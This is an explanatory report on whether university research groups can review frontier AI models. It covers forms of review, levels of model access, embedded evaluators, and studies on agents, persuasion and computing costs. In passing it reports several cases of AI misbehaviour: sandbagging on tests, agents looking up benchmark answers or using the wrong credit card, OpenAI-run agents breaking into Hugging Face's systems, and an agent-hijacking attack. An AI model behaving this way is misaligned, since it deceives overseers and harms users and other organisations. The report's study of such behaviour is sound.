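# Academic research groups as reviewers of frontier AI models

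## What a review of a frontier model involves and who does it now

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build these models. They also do most of the testing that informs decisions about whether to train a model further, run it internally or release it. In a review, people outside the developer assess the model, or the developer's evidence about it, to inform one of these decisions.

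Reviewers are scarce. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman put the number of evaluation organisations worldwide at a few dozen. He runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes laws on independent checks of AI companies. Universities are an obvious place to look for more reviewers, because they employ many people trained to design experiments and find fault with other people's. "Review" covers several different jobs, so whether university groups (a professor with students, postdoctoral researchers and sometimes engineers) can do it depends largely on the job, although the usual objection is that they cannot.

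### What outside reviewers do

At its simplest, an evaluation is a set of questions or scenarios that researchers put to a model, followed by an analysis of the responses. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for misbehaviour such as lying, and a few examine the company's safety procedures rather than the model. Testing has become harder as models have become agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots. To test an agent, reviewers also need a harness, the software around the model that lets it run commands and use tools. A badly built harness can make a capable model look weak.

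OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides outside reviews into three forms. The first is independent evaluation, in which outsiders run their own tests on the model. For GPT-5, outside teams tested how well the model worked alone on long tasks, whether it schemed or deceived, whether it could plan laboratory work in biology, and how good it was at hacking. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints (versions of the model saved before release), some of its own results, and sometimes versions with fewer safeguards. Several teams also read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. This text can expose sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test.

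The second form is methodology review, in which outsiders check the developer's tests, data and reasoning without repeating the tests. OpenAI's example is gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The worry was that a malicious actor could fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen data, until it became dangerous in biology or hacking. OpenAI did the worst-case fine-tuning itself. Over several weeks it showed outside assessors its test records and the details of its method, collected their recommendations and changed the procedure in response. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the rest. OpenAI says it chose this form because the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that few bodies outside the major laboratories have. That reason is plausible and applies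 to nearly every outside reviewer, including universities, although OpenAI is not a neutral judge of which kind of scrutiny suits it best.

The third part of a review is expert probing. OpenAI invited specialists to work through biological scenarios they devised themselves, using a "helpful-only" version of the model that answers any request, however harmful. The specialists then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Reviewers need people who know what goes wrong at a laboratory bench for this work, but they don't need a computing cluster or software engineers.

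The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, sorts reviews by what they are for. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three functions:

- **Confirmation:** outsiders check whether the developer did its own assessment properly and whether the evidence supports its conclusions.
- **Robustness:** outsiders test the same safety claims by different methods, which includes trying to break the safeguards as an attacker would.
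- **Supplementation:** outsiders lend the developer expertise or hands that it lacks.

OpenAI's independent evaluations mostly serve robustness, its methodology reviews serve confirmation, and its expert probing is closest to supplementation. These matches are approximate. The Forum's category of confirmation also includes replication, in which assessors rerun the developer's own tests, and holistic review, in which they follow the whole argument from test results to a conclusion such as "this model cannot meaningfully help build a biological weapon" and look for weak steps or unstated assumptions.

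Replicating a test and reviewing its methodology catch different errors. Someone who replicates a test may discover that the scoring code was faulty or that the result flips when the prompt changes slightly, but replication takes considerable time and computing. A methodology reviewer will miss the faulty code but may notice that a test of "bioweapon capability" only measures textbook microbiology, an error that even a perfect replication would repeat.

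### When reviewers test, and what they can see

Pre-release access is permission to test a model, or an unfinished version of it, before the developer offers it to the public. A review at this stage can still change the release, but the developer sets the timetable. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to test the model Astra before its release. NPR reports that SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that period and then got four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Reviewers also get little time to prepare. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often have 10 to 14 days' notice.

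A post-release review cannot stop the release, but it can inform customers, regulators and decisions about the next model. Anyone with an account or a copy of the weights can start one without asking the developer. METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own, has reviewed models both with and without the developer's involvement. In its list of past reviews, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 appear as partnerships with the developer, while DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from a Chinese company, are labelled "No company involvement".

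Reviews are now also useful for decisions other than whether to release a model. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the reviewing that followed concerns models during training and internal use.

Reviewers differ in how much of a model they can see, as well as when they see it. With black-box access, they see only the model's outputs, usually through an API, which lets outsiders send queries to a model running on the developer's computers. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word or word fragment. White-box access lets reviewers see and alter everything, including the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it.

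Actual arrangements do not fit neatly on this scale. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) had API access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (evidently one without the usual guardrails) and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its harness and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. On the three-colour scale this is black-box access with a little grey, but METR could ask things that no customer could. So it matters which version of the model reviewers get and what they can learn from documents and staff. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says auditors "need access to people, primarily" and that a million documents are about as useful to them as none.

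### Who reviews now

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, have the longest-running official role in reviewing frontier models. Both were originally called AI Safety Institutes. Their first joint pre-release evaluation, in November 2024, tested the biological, hacking and software skills of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the hacking tasks at non-expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level. The American institute worked under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that cover testing before and after release.

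OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's review of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI had early access, which it used to learn how the system fitted together. After release, the team found two security flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker. A shorter review might well have ended there, but with further work the team combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time.

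METR perhaps has the widest range of the specialist nonprofits. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, is partnering with the UK institute, and advises the European AI Office on technical matters. It takes no payment for risk assessments, though developers give it free use of their models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, a large sum by the standards of academic research. Besides running tests, METR reviews methodology. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of an Anthropic risk report, drew on a version of the report with five passages that the public cannot read, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In an earlier review for Anthropic, METR also interviewed key employees.

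Other organisations have a narrower focus. Apollo Research looks for deception, scheming and sabotage, and it compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. SecureBio covers biology, and a firm called Irregular has assessed hacking ability.

### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside a developer for a period, with access to staff and internal systems. The idea was put into practice soon after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed it on September 12, 2026, in an essay that urged AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match him. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that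 the company concedes the comparison is imperfect.

Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work for now. Faculty's staff are to observe models during training and talk to employees. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Anthropic had not yet settled the details in September.

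METR followed on October 15. Six of its employees have desks and company hardware at Anthropic and roughly the same system access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models as off limits. Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR's staff may also work with its competitors, according to Clubic, and for a similar reason METR's researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see what the six are doing. The arrangement is therefore not full white-box access, though it is the deepest access that either company has announced.

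Anthropic is building three tiers of external review. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. The second tier gives them more information and the right to publish subject to redactions, and the third adds employee-like access. SecureBio is in the first tier, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Only METR has reached the third. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI speeds up the company's own research, but the public version lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it.

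OpenAI announced four embedded assessors on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. Apollo will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to judge, among other things, whether training gave the model any incentive to subvert its developers and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward) and also expects to test the company's monitoring. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which specialises in reading the internals of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz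 thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In the Forum's terms it is supplementation, and whether it counts as a review is debatable.

Critics immediately objected to OpenAI's limits on assessors. Apollo's team must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with any employee it has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack channels. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that the company in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams, and that its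 agreement with METR is narrower than METR had proposed. The critics are right that assessors get less access than employees, but they get far more than any outsider gets through an API, since they can draw on checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records as each task requires.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names a university as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and mentions early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, so a university could still join. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. At least one academic is involved through a separate nonprofit, as Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, leads Transluce.

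### Reviewing capacity

A body's reviewing capacity is the number of reviews of adequate depth that it can finish in time to affect the decision they concern. Each review uses up several inputs, such as computing, staff time and access to the model, and the scarcest of them sets the limit. If a body has a supply $S_i$ of input $i$ in a year, and one review needs an amount $n_i$ of it, then

$$R = \min_i \frac{S_i}{n_i}$$

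where $R$ is the number of reviews per year.

A hypothetical university group has eight full-time researchers, or 96 person-months a year, and 100,000 hours on specialised AI chips. Each of its reviews takes 10,000 chip-hours and 24 person-months, the same amount of labour as Apollo's assignment at OpenAI (six people for four months). One developer has agreed to let the group test one unreleased model this year.

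| Input | Yearly supply | Need per review | Reviews it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 100,000 chip-hours | 10,000 chip-hours | 10 |
| Staff | 96 person-months | 24 person-months | 4 |
| Access | 1 agreement | 1 agreement | 1 |

The group can do one review. Doubling its computing would raise the first row to 20 but leave the total at one, so a funder who looked only at the computing row could spend a lot of money without getting any more reviews. A second access agreement would let the group do two reviews, and each further agreement would add one more, up to four. To do more than that, the group would have to hire.

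The formula assumes that inputs cannot replace one another, but to some extent they can. In the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site and far more material than they could read, so they used computing in place of staff and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that the investigators wrote that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Access can also replace a group's own computing, since OpenAI is supplying Apollo with the computing for its tests. Reviewers can also reduce what each review requires by doing less, as SecureBio did with Astra, though this makes the review less thorough. The formula also uses yearly totals, but a group with ample staff over a year may have nobody free in the two weeks when a developer asks for a review.

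The formula still holds, but the needs $n_i$ differ so much between kinds of review that a single figure for "university reviewing capacity" would mean very little. The gpt-oss fine-tuning required a laboratory's infrastructure, while reviewing it required several weeks, the documents and people who could read them critically.

### The case against universities

The case that university groups can contribute little comes in pieces, usually from people who have one particular obstacle in mind. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

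1. **Computing.** Reviewing a frontier model takes more computing than university groups have.
2. **Access.** It also takes access to weights, internals or unreleased models, and developers do not give this to university groups.
3. **Publication.** Academic careers reward novel papers that anyone may read, whereas a review is often routine and partly confidential.
4. **Grants.** Research grants arrive slowly and pay for fixed plans, while developers replace their models within months.
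5. **Staff.** The people who could do the work leave for better-paid jobs in industry.
6. **Conclusion.** Therefore, university groups cannot supply a useful share of the reviewing that frontier models need.

The argument is stronger than it looks because its conclusion can hold even if four of its five premises are refuted. The scarcest input sets the limit, so if access alone is missing and nothing can replace it, $R$ is zero, however much computing the university buys and however loyal its postdocs are.

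The argument is weaker in another respect, because its conclusion covers reviewing in general, while each premise fits only some kinds of review. The computing premise is strongest for worst-case fine-tuning and is almost irrelevant to a microbiologist who spends a week probing a model that runs on OpenAI's machines. The access premise is false for open-weight models. Publication, grants and staff mainly affect one row of the table, the supply of capable people who are free at the right moment, and better pay or faster funding might increase that supply without any developer's consent. A defender of the argument has to show, for each kind of review that matters, that at least one premise holds and that no affordable remedy would remove the obstacle it describes.

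## What university groups have reviewed so far

University groups' record with frontier models is a fairer way to judge the case against them than any general argument about money or incentives. Much of their work has been creating tests that other people run. The rest is mostly studying models already on sale and scrutinising what companies publish. Academics are also involved in almost every other kind of organisation that reviews models, so it matters which work counts as a university's.

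### Which teams count

A university group is a research team in which a university's employees or students do most of the work and the researchers answer to the university, not to a client or host organisation, for what they test and conclude. Outside funding doesn't disqualify a group, since most academic research relies on grants and a stricter rule would exclude almost every group.

If a developer hires a biology professor for a week of red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out how it fails, the developer gains a reviewer, but her university hasn't reviewed the model. She works for the developer that week, and the developer sets her task and may also draw the conclusions. Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators for their time, and its own experts then rate how harmful the model's outputs were and write the reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's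 *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, a speaker describing OpenAI's practice lists its Red Teaming Network separately from research collaborations such as its work with a Stanford centre on HELM, a broad set of standard tests for language models.

A company or nonprofit founded by academics is not a university group either, even if the founder remains a professor. Transluce, whose leader is at Berkeley, is one example. Its success would be some evidence that academics can review frontier models, and perhaps also that they have to do it outside the university.

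A doctoral student on secondment to a government institute stays enrolled, and the university may keep paying the stipend. But the institute sets the task, arranges access to the model and decides what the student may publish, so the review belongs to the institute. The secondment moves a few person-months of reviewing capacity from the university to the institute.

Joint papers are the hardest to classify, and they include two of the most substantial studies of 2026. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is university work with outside help. Six of the 24 people behind it work at the UK's AISI, but a core team of five Princeton researchers designed and ran the experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is less clearly university work. Three of its eight authors belong to both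 Oxford and AISI, AISI funded the study, and AISI's research board approved it alongside an Oxford ethics committee. AISI policy also stops the team from sharing most of the transcripts. Because Oxford did not govern the study alone, only part of the effort behind it counts as university reviewing capacity.

### Benchmarks and leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists academic groups among the "evaluation providers" that design benchmarks, publish scores and retire outdated tests. This is probably universities' most widely used contribution, but developers' own documents make it hard to see. System cards are the reports that developers publish about their models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched every evaluation cited in 75 of them to the organisation behind it, and found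 that 68% of the 519 evaluations were internal. The same few outside organisations recur across developers, and developers fund some of them. Such a count may well list a university's benchmark as internal if a developer runs it in house, so universities could have more influence on the tests than the figure suggests.

A benchmark becomes a review only when someone runs it on a model, and some university groups do this themselves. The largest recent effort is Princeton's leaderboard for AI agents. Agents' scores are comparable only if testers use the same harness. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, chose nine benchmarks and nine models, and found that earlier testers had used the same harness for four or more of those models on only two of the benchmarks. They built a platform that cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours by spreading the work over hundreds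 of rented machines. They used it to run 21,730 attempts at tasks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, for about $40,000.

Surprisingly, having a model reason for longer lowered its accuracy in most runs. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much to run.

The team also used a language model to search the agents' logs and found problems that the scores did not show. Some agents looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. Others used the wrong credit card to book flights. One harness for an airline-support benchmark leaked data to the agent, and the team had to discard the results because it discovered the leak only after it had paid for the runs. In another benchmark, an instruction not to guess led some models to withhold answers they had found. Reviewers of a developer's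 agent evaluations need to find errors like these, and a university group found them with ordinary customer access.

However, the leaderboard could not have informed a release decision, because the models were already public and the benchmarks left out cybersecurity, one of the abilities that developers worry about most when considering a release. It is better described as research that others have since used. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), for example, analyses the leaderboard's data, which had grown to 29,923 attempts by 54 models. Only nine of those models appear on every benchmark, and many combinations of model, harness and benchmark are missing because agent evaluations are expensive.

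The benchmarks themselves also need checking. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviews 445 of them for construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. About half of the articles discussed the validity of their benchmark, and nearly every one had a weakness in at least one area. These findings reflect poorly on universities, because the review mainly covers benchmarks common in mainstream academic research. It largely misses tests that companies released without peer review, so developers' own tests may be better or worse. Its checklist, written for people who build benchmarks, could also help a methodology reviewer judge a developer's tests.

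AI systems become harder to evaluate as they grow more complex. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluations, described the situation to NPR as "a mess." She said researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that each step from a single model towards several interacting agents adds variance to the result.

### Testing whether AI can out-argue people

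Some dangerous abilities, such as persuasion, show up only when a model interacts with people. To measure persuasion, reviewers need thousands of participants, a sound experimental design and an ethics committee, all of which universities are used to providing.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered each one, filing their plans before collecting data. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

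| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did an average of eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 43 who returned for coaching could practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The table's figure for the AI's lead over this group comes from a comparison within a single experiment. On that basis, coaching cut the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

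Limiting the AI's length and speed narrowed its lead over the human debaters more than coaching the humans did. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the team held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and a restricted one about 12. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely ($R^2 = 0.89$, where 1 is a perfect fit), and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well (0.75). Thirteen averages can't prove that making more claims increases persuasion, but together with the speed experiment they make it a good explanation.

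In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the model increased donations by 21.3% of the bonus, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6%.

When the team contacted the participants again in September 2026, the effects had largely faded. Among the people who re-rated their attitudes, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. No effect on donations remained. The study is strong evidence about single text conversations between strangers, but much weaker evidence that AI can change minds permanently. People who talk to a chatbot every day might still be affected more than people who did so once for a study.

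The results came too late to inform the release of the models tested, so the study is research rather than a release review. A developer could still use them to limit reply length in its next product. The follow-up improved the study considerably by showing that the effects fade, but it could only happen months after the conversations. A reviewer with five business days before a release could not have done it.

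### Judging research by AI agents

Developers want to know how much AI speeds up AI research, because a model that improves its successors could make progress very hard to control. METR studied this from inside Anthropic, and Kirgis and colleagues studied it from outside, using a method they call shadow evaluation.

An AI agent received the central question of a paper that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agent tried to answer the question and write its own paper, which an author of the original then graded as a conference reviewer would. Because the original was not public, the agent could not have found the answer online or memorised it during training. The grader had also spent months on the same problem, whereas conference reviewers often know little about the papers they receive.

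The team did this with two papers, one on the personas that language models can take on and how to control them, and the other on a way to detect that the tables of data a model is analysing have changed in character. In both cases the agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness. It had six days, $3,000 for model usage, further credit for AI chips, its own computer and access to the open web.

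One paper scored 2 ("Reject") on a scale from 1 to 6, and the other scored 1 ("Strong Reject"). The agents had done all the engineering. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. Their opening hypotheses resembled the human authors', but their judgment was much worse. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. AI reviewing tools flagged many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both also finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

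The researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness to check whether the original software had caused the failures. The second model failed in similar ways, although it used its whole budget in just over two days.

The study has obvious weaknesses, most of which the paper acknowledges. The sample is only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they say this could have affected the design. Biased grading probably doesn't explain scores this low, since the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft either, but it might matter a lot when the result is closer. Before the experiments, the team asked twelve of the coauthors for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered one question were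 too pessimistic about the engineering, expecting the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen.

The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research. Stronger models, including OpenAI's Astra, have also come out since, so the mid-2026 scores may already be out of date.

This research also covered released models, but it is closer to a release review than the leaderboard is. The same procedure would work on an unreleased model if a developer granted access, and it would address a question developers already ask before release. It depends on good unpublished research questions and on authors willing to spend days grading, and universities have more of both than METR or AISI could have in-house. The grading takes so much expert time that the team managed only two papers.

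### Scoring what companies disclose

A group that reviews documents doesn't need access to a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their main models, how the models behave and how people use them. The team, mostly from Stanford with members at Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, contacted 23 companies and scored 13. The average score was about 41, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each.

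The average had been 58 in 2024, and the team concludes that transparency has declined. The drop can't all be attributed to a change in behaviour, since the team also changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and xAI.

In 2024, every company submitted its own report. In 2025, the team had to gather the information itself for six of the 13 companies, and companies that prepare reports score considerably higher. Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing it used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

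Several of the gaps would matter to any model reviewer. Companies often described their evaluations in too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, and a model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

The index took a year to produce, which is too slow to help decide whether to release a particular model. It can inform customers and regulators, though, and it has changed what companies do. For the 2024 edition, the team asked developers to submit reports and spent months discussing them with company employees. Each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The change was in disclosure rather than model safety, but few outside projects have such direct evidence of an effect.

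### Whether developers acted on the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looks for such effects across the whole field. The centre is part of Harvard, and the study is an example of university work that needs only public documents. It draws 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classifies 211 of these findings as adverse results that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of those meet its criteria for significant risk.

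For 154 of the 179 (86%), the paper identified no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding.

That is a demanding standard, and 86% is not the share of findings that companies ignored. A developer may fix a flaw quietly, or fix it in the next model without mentioning who found it. Some companies may also have known about a problem before outsiders published it. But when a fix isn't visible, the public can't check that it happened, and a university group can't use it to show funders that its reviews are useful.

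The study's abstract gives no separate figure for universities, so their findings may have fared better or worse than those of AISI or METR. There is some reason to expect worse, because a group that tests a public model usually has no agreement that obliges the developer to reply, whereas OpenAI publicly answered its invited assessors' recommendations on gpt-oss. However, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies, which control the terms whether or not they invited the evaluator.

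The Belfer paper documents some uptake in government policy for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and just one case involved binding action.

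## How much computing a review needs

No university project so far has needed a large computing cluster. Princeton's leaderboard cost about $40,000, and each agent that attempted a NeurIPS paper had a budget of $3,000 for model usage. Perhaps most reviews are cheap, or perhaps academics attempt only the ones they can afford. Whether universities have enough computing depends on how many GPUs (the specialised chips that train and run AI models) a review needs, as well as how many academics have. A review can need anywhere from none to thousands, but people who say that universities lack the computing usually point to how few academics have.

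### What university groups have

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some of the better equipped could keep four for weeks, or get eight to sixteen for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then Nvidia's newest GPUs for data centres. Most (85%) had no budget for renting computers in the cloud, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not spread a job over several machines. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for a GPU, and a professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four GPUs.

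The sample is small, and the team recruited respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack. About 60% of them were doctoral students, who may not know what their department could borrow. The survey dates from 2024, but there seems to be no newer one of the same kind, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still relies on it.

Published papers give a more recent but less direct measure. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found a median of four GPUs, in accepted papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers on language processing. Of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, only 11.7% used nine or more. By 2025, the median paper's hardware was nearly 14 times as powerful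 as in 2020, mostly because researchers had newer GPUs, and was equivalent to about four A100s (the generation before the H100).

Both samples include authors from industry, so academics alone may have less computing power. But papers often understate how many GPUs their authors used. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with the authors' own accounts and found that 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than their paper reported, while 15% had used fewer. Four GPUs is a reasonable estimate of what one academic project can count on.

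*Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs, mainly A100s, per 1,000 active users across institutions in 2024. At that ratio, a university with 1,000 active users could lend a group fourteen GPUs for a week by making other users wait. For a short job, getting priority may therefore be a bigger obstacle than a lack of hardware.

### The divide between industry and academia

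The largest companies have far more computing power than academic groups. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) studied 650 notable models. Among the quarter that took the most computing to train by the standards of their time, the share produced by academic laboratories fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. In papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware that was, on average, five times as powerful as other teams'.

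Access to computing varies widely within both academia and industry. Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023) surveyed 312 language-processing researchers in July 2021 for *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* and found no evidence that industry in general had significantly more computing than academia. Of those who gave a number, 62% had fewer than eight GPUs, while fifteen people had access to 86% of all the GPUs reported. The divide that year was probably between a few very well-equipped teams, most often in large companies, and everyone else.

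Besiroglu and colleagues worry that academics who can't build large models will also scrutinise them less, but their own data give some reason to doubt this. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Training one of the larger versions was already too expensive for some academic projects, but studying a finished one was not. The computing divide between industry and academia is good evidence about who can build frontier models, but the computing needed to review one depends on what reviewers do with it.

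### Querying a model through an API

A reviewer who queries a model through an API needs no GPUs but pays for tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads and writes. If a test has $N$ runs, each with $t_{in}$ input tokens and $t_{out}$ output tokens, and the prices per million tokens are $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$, the cost is

$$C = N \times \frac{t_{in}\,p_{in} + t_{out}\,p_{out}}{10^6}$$

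Suppose a group tests an agent 5,000 times, and each run uses 500,000 input tokens at $4 per million and 50,000 output tokens at $20 per million. Each run costs $2 for input and $1 for output, so the whole test costs $15,000, less than the $19,000 that Khandelwal and colleagues give as the price of a single A100.

The bill could be lower. Agents use so much input because the harness resends the record of the model's work at every step, and developers charge much less for text the model has recently processed. If 80% of the input were repeated text at a tenth of the price, the test would cost $7,800. A group can also do fewer runs. With 5,000 runs, the standard error on a success rate of 50% is 0.7 percentage points. With 500 it is 2.2 points, which is precise enough for many decisions, and the cost falls to $1,500 even without the discount. However, the smaller test is poor at detecting rare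 misbehaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, the chance of missing it is 61% with 500 runs and less than 1% with 5,000.

The bill could also be much higher. Comparing nine models at $15,000 each would cost $135,000, and a group that later finds a fault in its harness has to pay again. Published costs vary widely. Princeton's leaderboard cost a little under $2 per attempt. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a long-document test that cost $5,000 to run on GPT-4. It also notes that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and at that rate $15,000 would cover five tasks.

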